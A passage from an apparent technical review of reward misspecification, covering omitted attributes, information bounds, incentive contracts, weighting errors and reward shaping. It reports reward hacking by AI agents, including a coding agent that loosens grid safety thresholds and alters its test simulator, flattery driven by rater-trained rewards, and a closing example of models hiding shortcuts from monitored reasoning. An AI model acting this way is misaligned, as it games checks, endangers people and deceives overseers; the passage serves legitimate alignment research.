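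If the reward includes only a, b and c, the robot lowers d to −10, which frees almost one unit of budget. The other three then share almost four units, and each rises to ln(4/3), or about 0.29. The proxy reward rises by 0.86, but the true reward falls from 0 to 0.86 − 10, or about −9.1. The table gives the final true reward for other numbers of included attributes and other floors.

| Attributes in the reward | Floor at −1 | Floor at −10 | Floor at −100 |
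|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | −0.4 | −9.1 | −99.1 |
| Two | −1.0 | −18.6 | −198.6 |
| One | −1.9 | −28.6 | −298.6 |

Each attribute the designer adds to the reward reduces the loss. But unless the reward includes all four, the loss grows without limit as the floor drops.

Most of the damage adds very little to the proxy reward, which rises by 0.57 when d falls from 0 to −1 but by only 0.00006 when d falls from −9 to −10. A robot that stopped after the first step would have two thirds of the available proxy gain and a true reward of −0.4. Gaining the remaining third lowers the true reward by another 8.7.

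A reward that includes fewer attributes can also be safer than one that includes more. Suppose that d can fall to −100 and the other three only to −1. A reward that includes a, b and c ends at −99.1, while a reward that includes only d ends at −1.9. The shorter reward is far safer because it includes the attribute that can fall the furthest. But designers may find such an attribute hard to measure, as community well-being is for the recommender.

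The recommender loses much less. With a limit on the sum of squares, pushing an attribute below zero uses up budget, so the robot has no reason to push diversity or well-being that low, and the loss is bounded. Rewarding two of the four attributes ends with a true reward of 14.1, compared with a best possible 20. Strictly, this budget satisfies the model's assumptions only for positive values, since the model requires C to rise with every attribute everywhere.

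How soon the harm appears depends on where the robot starts. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, argues that people usually find the improvements that involve no trade-offs, so we should expect most systems to be at a Pareto optimum already, where improving any objective harms another. Optimizing a proxy from there does harm from the first step. The four-attribute example starts at a Pareto optimum.

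If all four attributes start at −2 instead, they use only about 0.54 of the 4 units, and the rest are free for the robot to use. A robot rewarded for a, b and c can raise each of them to 0.25 without lowering d, which raises the true reward from −8 to −1.2. After that, it has to lower d to raise them further, and the true reward ends at −9.1, slightly below where it started.

Both theorems cover only rewards that drop whole attributes. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, lists everyday proxies including test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. A test score crudely reflects many of the things people value in education. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objects that a simplified reward can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true one.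 Cross and colleagues prove that such rewards can also lead to bad outcomes if they trade the attributes off at the wrong rates.

### How much information a safe reward must carry

A list of attributes assumes that someone has already divided what people want into separate items. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) don't use such a list, and instead ask how much information about the designer's wishes a reward function must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it.

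One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designers could patch either trick once they knew of it, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

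In their model, each policy leads, possibly with some randomness, to an outcome, which is a complete record of what happens. The true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent knows its environment thoroughly and picks whichever policy earns the most proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic when its expected true reward falls below a safety threshold, set somewhere between what two reference agents would achieve. The first agent follows a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot whose joints follow the output of an untrained neural network will fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second agent is highly capable but maximises a reward function that contains no information, such as an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. It would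 do all it could to produce images that score well, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. The paper concentrates on cases where the second agent does much worse than the first.

The bound uses two more quantities, mutual information and attainability. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, the two things are the proxy reward and the true reward. If the designer describes their wishes in a message of k bits and the agent builds the proxy from that message alone, the mutual information cannot exceed k bits. The attainability of an outcome is the best chance that an agent that knows its environment has of bringing about exactly that outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

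Write V for the safety threshold, p for the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and q for a baseline: the average true reward from maximising an uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V, then

mutual information ≥ (1/p) · [ V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)) ]

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy problem. In it, 1 percent of outcomes are safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The outcomes are randomly divided into a million groups. Only one group will be possible in the environment, and the designer must write the reward without knowing which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that scores highest under the designer's reward. For the agent to end up safe half the time, the top-scoring outcomes must be safe in half the groups on average. Raising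 a group's chance of a safe top outcome from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits, which is the value of the square bracket for V = 0.5 and q = 0.01. For a million groups, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits.

These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on one of them. The table keeps the threshold at 0.5.

| Baseline q | Highest attainability p | Minimum information |
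|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 23 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9.0 million bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |

Making the baseline ten thousand times smaller raises the requirement about fourfold. Making attainability a thousand times smaller raises it a thousandfold.

A figure of 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, writing down one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket in the formula reflects how many bits it takes to pick out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, fewer than seven bits will identify one, however long the full record is. The terabyte estimate fits only if almost no outcomes are safe.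 If a larger share is safe, nearly all of the bound's size has to come from low attainability.

### Bits of information and lines of code

The bound is on information about what the designer wants, not on lines of code or network parameters. An untrained reward model may have billions of parameters but contains no information about what anyone wants. Training it on human choices adds only the information in those choices, which is at most one bit for each choice between two given answers. A reward model trained only on such choices would therefore need at least 2.3 million of them to meet the bound in the example.

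A reward function written in 1,000 bits of code cannot contain more than 1,000 bits of information about its writer's wishes, so a one-line formula would fall far short of the example's bound. But a longer function does not necessarily contain more information. In the driving reward that counts a crash twice, the repair-cost term adds little information beyond the collision term. A single line of code that calls a large trained model, meanwhile, can contain as much information as that model does. Designers therefore cannot tell which of two rewards is simpler in this sense by counting terms.

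A reward can also carry enough information and still be dangerous. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an agent sets two switches, giving four possible settings. The agent values three of these as humans do, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. A capable agent would therefore choose the crash. In a world with a million settings, a reward with one such error would still contain nearly all the information about what the designer wants. Cross and colleagues prove that such rewards exist, but note that their proofs do not show how likely training is to produce one.

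### What the information bound assumes

The bound treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, even one that differs only in the time stamp on a log file. This assumption is plainly false for human preferences. Learned reward models are useful only because it is false, which lets them generalise from answers people have judged to similar answers nobody has judged.

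Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second version of the bound, in which they group outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The designer then only has to convey information about cells, and attainability becomes the chance that a capable agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cell. Larger cells are generally easier to reach, which would weaken the bound.

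They argue that generalisation is still unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so the cell is exactly as hard to reach as a single outcome and the bound does not change.

The minimum depends heavily on that extra assumption. Consider another illustrative calculation, in which environments are deterministic, each cell contains a million outcomes, and any particular outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, a cell has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the minimum drops to 3.7 bits. Real environments presumably lie between these extremes, but the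 paper does not measure where.

The theorem also assumes that the outcomes an environment allows reveal nothing about which outcomes are good, and that the designer fixes the reward before learning anything about the environment. In the toy problem, a designer who could wait to see which of the million groups was possible would need to convey about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million, because almost all of the 2.3 million bits cover groups that turn out not to be possible.

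Marklund and colleagues limit their result to what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes. It does not cover objectives that score the agent's actions directly, such as imitating what people do. Imitation is safer in this respect, but it gives up much of the benefit people hope for from very capable systems. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but an agent that learns by imitation would need examples of people doing it.

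The last assumption is that the agent is fully capable, meaning that it understands its environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, but the systems trained on those objectives may behave differently from a fully capable agent. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen. A frozen system is not explicitly maximising anything, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

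### Protection without a complete reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that designers cannot write down everything they care about, and they change how the robot uses an incomplete reward. Neither paper concludes that designers should try to write a complete one.

One change is to forbid side effects. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy equals the true reward with those attributes held there, then every gain in proxy reward is an equal gain in true reward. In the example where all four attributes started at −2, a robot with a reward for three of them would raise the true reward from −8 to −1.2 and stop, without then lowering the fourth. It could not reach the best possible state, where the true reward is 0. Forbidding side effects is hard in practice because the robot has to leave alone a large number of attributes that nobody has listed for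 it. Existing methods try to avoid this problem by limiting how much the robot changes the world as a whole.

Another change is to let the person revise the reward as the robot works. This alone guarantees nothing, because a sufficiently wasteful robot might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the reward omits, for a tiny gain in one it includes, before the person could react. The person's best policy against the worst possible robot is to switch it off immediately.

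Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only to raise named ones. The person names the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, the ones where a unit of budget currently does the most good. Close to the current state, any increase in proxy reward then also increases true reward. Further away, the ranking of sensitivities may change, so the person has to update the reward before the robot gets that far. The guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how fast people respond, and not to interfere with the person's ability to change its reward. It ends when too many attributes are equally sensitive for the person to choose between them.

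Combining the two changes gives the strongest result. In each round, the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. If the true reward has diminishing returns and the budget has a convex shape, this process converges to the best possible state.

In the four-attribute example, suppose the attributes start with 1.7, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.3 units of the budget, for a true reward of −0.77. The true reward is most sensitive to the attribute with 0.3 units and least sensitive to the one with 1.7. Rewarding the robot for those two makes it split their 2 units equally, which raises the true reward to −0.09. A second round with the other two attributes brings all four to 1 unit each and the true reward to its maximum of 0. The robot reaches the optimum here even though the reward never includes more than two attributes at once. Under a fixed reward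 that included three of the four, the true reward would end at −9.1 if the robot were free to lower the fourth attribute's contribution to a floor of −10.

Marklund and colleagues also recommend learning preferences continually. The designer can give feedback on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can look in the environment for evidence of what people want. They present this as a promising direction and leave the conditions under which it prevents catastrophe to future work.

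They do prove a result about limiting capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving far from that starting point. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy reward and some positive level of optimisation pressure will make the agent do better than any uninformed policy. Laidlaw and colleagues apply the same principle when they penalise an agent for straying from a base policy.

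The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. Under slight pressure, the noise favours no particular policy on average, so the faint copy moves the agent towards better ones. The benefit is proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true reward, so it is zero if they are all equally good. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but a designer's actual reward may have errors that are less evenly spread than random noise. The theorem also does not establish how much pressure is safe, and limiting the pressure limits how much good the agent can do.

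## When a reward names the right things but weights them wrongly

A cleaning robot whose reward weights cleaning the kitchen at five times its true value can do more harm than one whose reward ignores the kitchen. Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts, where an employer usually wants several things from a worker, can measure only some of them, and has to decide how much to pay for each.

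### Paying for several tasks at once

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. A footnote mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

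In the model, a worker divides effort t = (t₁, …, tₙ) among several tasks. The effort is worth B(t) to the employer and costs the worker C(t). The employer sees only noisy measurements x of the results, and pays a wage of αᵀx + β. The numbers in α are pay rates, one for each measurement, and play the same role as the weights in a reward function. The worker chooses t to maximize pay minus C(t), and the employer sets the rates knowing this.

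Suppose a teacher works on basic skills (task 1) and thinking skills (task 2), and only basic skills can be measured. The best pay rate for basic skills is

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

divided by a factor that allows for measurement noise and the teacher's dislike of risk. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort that the teacher withdraws from thinking skills for each extra unit spent on basic skills. To take some illustrative numbers, let B₁ be 3 and B₂ be 5. If the ratio is 0.4, the expression equals 1 and a small bonus makes sense. If it is 0.8, the expression equals −1, and the employer would do better to penalise good test results. Paying the true value of 3 would be too much in both cases. The best weight on one task therefore depends on what happens to another task that the contract leaves out.

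Sometimes the best bonus is zero. In another example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether he is courteous and careful, and the job is worth nothing without courtesy and care. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it however the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed makes him put all his effort into speed. They prove that the best linear contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if he does not mind risk.

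An untrained robot has no such willingness to work, so its designer cannot leave out the reward. A language model that already behaves reasonably well before reinforcement learning is closer to the contractor. Rewarding it for one easily measured quality may weaken other qualities it would otherwise have kept.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that contracts paying for something other than the employer's real objective generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even from a worker who is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a related result of his, that an employer should weaken incentives when its accounts weight the sources of profit incorrectly. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is to apply less optimisation pressure when the weights are doubtful.

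### From pay contracts to AI rewards

According to *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield first treated a reward model as a contract in 2019 and attributed reward hacking to gaps in that contract. Their account was mostly conceptual. Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) turns the idea into a model based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's.

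In their model, the quality of an AI system's work has N dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and dimension i has a true weight wᵢ. The evaluation scores only K of them, giving dimension i the weight rᵢ. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among all N dimensions, with diminishing returns on each. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the score drives the agent's behaviour. The remainder, 1 − λ, comes from values that the agent has already absorbed and that match the designer's. The agent then acts as if each dimension had the effective weight

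- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation scores it
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation leaves it out

The distortion index, Dᵢ, is a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. It equals 1 − λ for every unscored dimension and is higher for every scored one. Wang and Huang prove that the agent therefore divides its effort differently than the designer would and produces less total value. No unscored dimension gets more effort than it should. The neglect is milder than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on missing attributes, because the agent still has some incentive to serve the unscored dimensions and cannot give them negative effort.

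Designers can estimate the index before deployment by computing how strongly a reward model responds to each dimension and asking experts how much each one matters. Wang and Huang apply the index to flattery. Human raters may struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one. If they do, a reward model trained on their ratings will give too much weight to satisfaction relative to accuracy, and Wang and Huang's model predicts that the agent will put too much effort into pleasing people.

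### Whether scoring one more dimension helps

The proof shows that some distortion remains as long as the evaluation leaves anything out, but not that distortion falls steadily as the evaluation covers more.

Suppose three dimensions each have a true weight of 1, quality is the square root of effort, total effort is 1, and 90% of the agent's motive comes from the score. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights. The designer would want a third of the effort on each dimension, for a total value of 1.73. (This example is not from Wang and Huang's paper.)

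| Weights in the score | Share of effort on each dimension | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.19 |
| [1, 1, 0] | 49.8%, 49.8%, 0.5% | 1.48 |
| [1, 10, 0] | 1.2%, 98.8%, 0.01% | 1.11 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1.73 |

Scoring a second dimension at its true weight helps a lot, but scoring it at ten times that weight is worse than leaving it out, because the agent nearly abandons the first dimension, even though the first dimension's weight is still correct. The break-even point is about 5.7 times the true weight, and any smaller positive weight is better than leaving the dimension out. Even half the true weight gives a value of 1.44.

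A score that covers nothing, like the fixed wage discussed earlier, would also give 1.73, because the agent would act only on its own motives, which this model assumes are correct. Weakening the score has a similar effect, as Baker's result suggests. If only 10% of the agent's motive comes from the score, the reward with the tenfold error gives a value of 1.63 instead of 1.11.

The example also shows that, when total effort is fixed, whether a scored dimension gets too much effort depends on how its distortion index compares with the others. Wang and Huang instead state that a dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. In the table, the first dimension's index is exactly 1 in every row, but its share of the effort ranges from 1.2% to 98%.

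Adding a dimension to the score can lower the total value even when every weight is correct. With twenty equally valued dimensions and the other assumptions unchanged, scoring one dimension gives a total value of 2.66. Scoring a second at its true weight lowers the value to 2.57, and it then rises to 2.64 with a third and 2.75 with a fourth. The value drops at first because the unscored dimensions lose effort. Nineteen of them share 16% of the effort when the score covers one dimension, but the remaining eighteen share only 8% when it covers two. Because returns diminish, even small amounts of effort on those dimensions add substantial value.

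This affects Wang and Huang's claim about agents that use tools. They assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality, such as whether the agent uses it properly, and that many pairs of tools add another. If every pair does, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A designer who can check five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Under these assumptions, coverage does fall as tools are added. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a given level of coverage. But this requires distortion to rise whenever coverage falls, which they have not proved and which the twenty-dimension example contradicts.

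They also argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator is. But in their model, the designer's objective is a single weighted sum, so a score equal to that sum would cause no distortion.

Only the ratios between weights affect how a reward ranks policies, so a reward with one term has no weight to get wrong. Each further term adds a ratio that the designer must estimate, and an error in that ratio changes how much effort goes to every other term. This risk of error is a better argument for short rewards than a count of loopholes. But leaving a term out gives it a weight of zero, which is also wrong if the designer cares about it. In the three-dimension example, a designer who can estimate the second weight to within a factor of five should include that term.

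### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic experiment on different kinds of reward error. They built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: motorway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some used the wrong stand-in for what the designer wanted, and one measured the right thing over too narrow an area. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether the true reward fell.

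| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Stand-in | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for health costs too small | Weight | No |
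| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Stand-in | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Stand-in | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Stand-in | Yes |

Hacking occurred with five of the nine proxies: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with wrong stand-ins, and the one with too narrow a scope. Network size varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. With four proxies the change was sudden, because networks above a certain size used a different strategy.

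When the proxy was average speed, only the larger networks blocked the ramp, as in the traffic example from Laidlaw and colleagues. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. The policy that Pan and colleagues used as a trustworthy comparison for this proxy had a single hidden layer of four units.

Larger networks in the pandemic simulator imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But early restrictions were politically damaging because the public could not yet see much sign of infection, and the proxy did not include this harm. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost the patient more overall.

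Other kinds of optimisation pressure mattered besides size. Training for longer on the Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. The table shows no hacking for this proxy, so the count for wrong weights would be two in four if it included longer training. In the traffic task, finer control over the cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic simulator, more testing of the population, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly.

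Most of the proxy rewards correlated positively with the true reward, including some that led to hacking. The correlation was weaker for trained policies than for policies from the first 1% of training, which suggests that checking only early policies would have overstated how well the proxies tracked the true reward.

At first sight, the results suggest that omissions are more dangerous than wrong weights, and the case looks stronger if some of the errors are reclassified. Pan and colleagues count ignoring political cost as a wrong stand-in, but it is an omission. Measuring traffic only near the merge omits the other roads, and the health-risk measure leaves out the price of insulin. All three omissions led to hacking, compared with one of the four wrong weights.

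But nine cases are few, and the researchers chose the size of each error. All four wrong weights gave one consideration too little weight, which puts them between the full reward and a reward that omits that consideration, so it is unsurprising that a partial penalty often worked better than none, as it did in the three-dimension example. None of the nine cases gave a secondary term many times its true weight, which is the main danger when designers add terms. The closest case is the Riverraid penalty for shooting, which the true reward did not contain. Larger networks still earned more true reward in that game because they flew better and survived longer, although some exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving.

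### What sets a term's weight in practice

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) examines where weights come from. In its experiments, a language model wrote complete reward functions for pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving. When given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often wrote a reward function no better aligned than one it wrote with no description.

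Their own method separates the choice of terms from the choice of weights. Language models first propose a small set of terms. The method then makes up pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two terms, such as fewer critical cases under a long lockdown against more cases under lighter rules. It calculates the weights from judgments of which outcome in each pair is better. The resulting rewards agreed with the true reward much more closely than rewards written directly. Agreement here means how similarly two rewards ranked 500 runs, all taken from training on the true reward. A policy trained on a flawed reward might find exploits that never appear in such runs.

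A training algorithm can also change a reward term's influence while its weight stays the same. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, generates several answers to the same question, adds up the reward terms for each, and favours answers whose total is above the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that terms whose scores vary more have more influence on training. If two unrelated terms have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98.

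They saw the effect when training models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward term for accuracy and another for readability. For a small Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence instead of Japanese, and it scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers rescaled the terms so that they varied equally, the figure rose to 68.8%. For another model, the judge preferred the translations produced after ordinary GRPO training to the original model's, even though their accuracy score had fallen. Rescaling gives the terms roughly equal influence, which is right only if the designer values them equally.

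Some terms are easier to satisfy than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). On problems from the AIME competition, the share of overlong answers fell from 85.6% to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 50.2%. Cutting the length term's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, which clearly rose only at 0.25. Rescaling each term separately did not solve this problem, because the model still learned the easy term first.

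Keeping both terms but awarding the length point only for correct answers worked better, because the model could no longer earn that point by giving up on correctness. Combined with separate rescaling, this raised AIME accuracy to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. Changing the length term's weight then had the gradual effect a designer would expect.

Designers can also correct a reward after seeing the behaviour it produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* attributes many failures to people misjudging how small rewards add up over time. Its method trains a policy on the flawed proxy, compares that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that people rate worse than the proxy does. In tests on Pan and colleagues' environments, this matched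 or outperformed learning a reward from scratch and needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good performance. The correction worked because its size was based on evidence about the exploit, but that evidence was unusually good because the experiments generated the comparisons from the true reward instead of asking people.

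## Whether extra terms and partial credit open loopholes

Shaping terms usually give the agent a bonus for progress, because it would otherwise almost never receive a reward. The Lego arm needed such bonuses, while the CoastRunners boat circled to collect them. Some bonuses provably leave the best policy unchanged and others change it, though Yang and colleagues regard every shaping term as something new to exploit.

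### How an agent farms a bonus for progress

Suppose an agent stands on a line, ten steps from a goal worth 10 points, and the run ends when it gets there. To guide it, the designer adds 1 point for every step toward the goal and subtracts nothing for a step away. An agent that steps back and forth earns a point every second step. Without discounting, its total grows without limit, while an agent that walks straight to the goal earns 20 points.

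In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it nearer the goal and lost none on the rest.

The obvious repair is to take the point back when the agent retreats. Each trip to and fro then sums to zero, at least without discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer chooses any function φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each situation. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

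F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, φ could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the agent approaches.

The rule works because almost everything cancels. Over a run that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so the two terms cancel. If the potential is bounded and equals zero where a run ends, only −φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the agent starts, as in Jenner and Gleave's grid, so it changes every policy's return equally.

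The table compares four designs for the agent on the line, with a discount factor of 0.99. The totals include the 10 points for the goal.

| Bonus | To and fro for ever | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.1 |
| +1 for a step nearer, nothing for a step back | 50.3 | 18.7 |
| +1 for a step nearer, −1 for a step back | 0.5 | 18.7 |
| Potential-based | 10.0 | 19.1 |

Discounting limits the total bonus the agent can farm, but the agent still scores far higher by never arriving. The potential-based bonus adds 10 points to both policies, so the gap between them stays at 9.1, the same as with no bonus. Subtracting a point for each step back also stops the farming here, but it changes the gap, and in another environment a change like that could alter which policy is best.

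Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding a difference of potentials is the only change that is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor. Any other bonus may make a worse policy optimal, though a designer who knows the environment well may be able to show that a particular bonus is safe.

A potential-based bonus works much like an initial guess about where to find reward. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives the bonus. For a broad class of policies, the two agents' behavior is also indistinguishable.

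The number of terms added to a reward does not determine whether the addition opens a loophole. A designer could build a potential from fifty quantities, such as the distance to the goal, the number of doors already open and the charge in the battery, and the reward would gain fifty terms without its optimum changing. The bicycle's reward gained only one term, but that term made circling more rewarding than reaching the goal.

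### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimum of the designer's original reward, even if that reward is bad. Osei (2026) gives a small demonstration in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of which are dirty. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward uses a sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty, so it cannot distinguish a clean square from a covered one. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

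An agent exploring at random rarely found the dirt or the bin, so Osei added a potential-based bonus for approaching the dirt, and then for approaching the bin when carrying some. After 500 training runs, the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. The bonus had not created the rug exploit and could not have removed it. Faster learning may bring an agent to an existing exploit sooner.

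Many shaping terms also lack the potential-based form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write shaping rewards for small grid puzzles and did not require the rewards to take that form. In one puzzle, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. Its success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 97.6% with a shaping reward that the model had revised after short training runs.

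However, shaping sometimes lowered success on puzzles the agent could already learn without it. On a five-by-five version of the puzzle, the model's first shaping reward lowered the success rate from 99.8% to 85.3%. On a puzzle that involved getting past lava, success fell from 64.4% to 38.2%, and revisions raised it only to 54.4%. The lava results varied widely between training runs.

One of the two most common faults was what they call reward flooding. Their automatic check flagged runs where the agent collected plenty of shaped reward but completed the task less than a fifth of the time. They treat a flag as a warning sign, not proof of hacking, and the check sometimes raised false alarms.

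How often the agent can collect a bonus also matters. A one-time bonus for picking up a key cannot accumulate, although it could still lead the agent to fetch a key it does not need. A bonus given at every step is more dangerous in a task that ends on success, because the agent stops receiving it once it succeeds.

### Penalties that close a loophole or hide it

Designers also add terms to stop an exploit they have already seen. Osei subtracted 2 points each time the cleaning robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. The retrained robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches. Its sensor score was still 23 out of a possible 24, so Osei could not have detected the improvement from the proxy reward alone.

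In this grid, the penalty covers every way of fooling the sensor. When the sensor stops detecting a patch of dirt, the robot has either delivered it, covered it or kept hold of it, so the gain in proxy reward over a run equals the true reward plus the number of penalised events. If the designer subtracted exactly 1 point per event, the total would equal the true reward, apart from the shaping. If the designer can list every exploit, an added term can therefore remove them, even though it makes the reward longer.

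The two robots differed in more than the penalty. The second one trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the robot without the penalty. The penalty removed the advantage of covering, but it apparently wasn't enough for the robot to learn the longer sequence of finding, lifting and delivering dirt. Osei also tested only one arrangement of the grid.

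A penalty can do harm when it applies to a sign of the exploit instead of the exploit itself. Suppose a designer penalises a language model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by continuing to take them without mentioning them.

Osei's robot could avoid its penalty only by not covering or keeping dirt, but a model penalised for its written reasoning can avoid the penalty by changing what it writes. People who read the reasoning to find exploits would then miss more of them.

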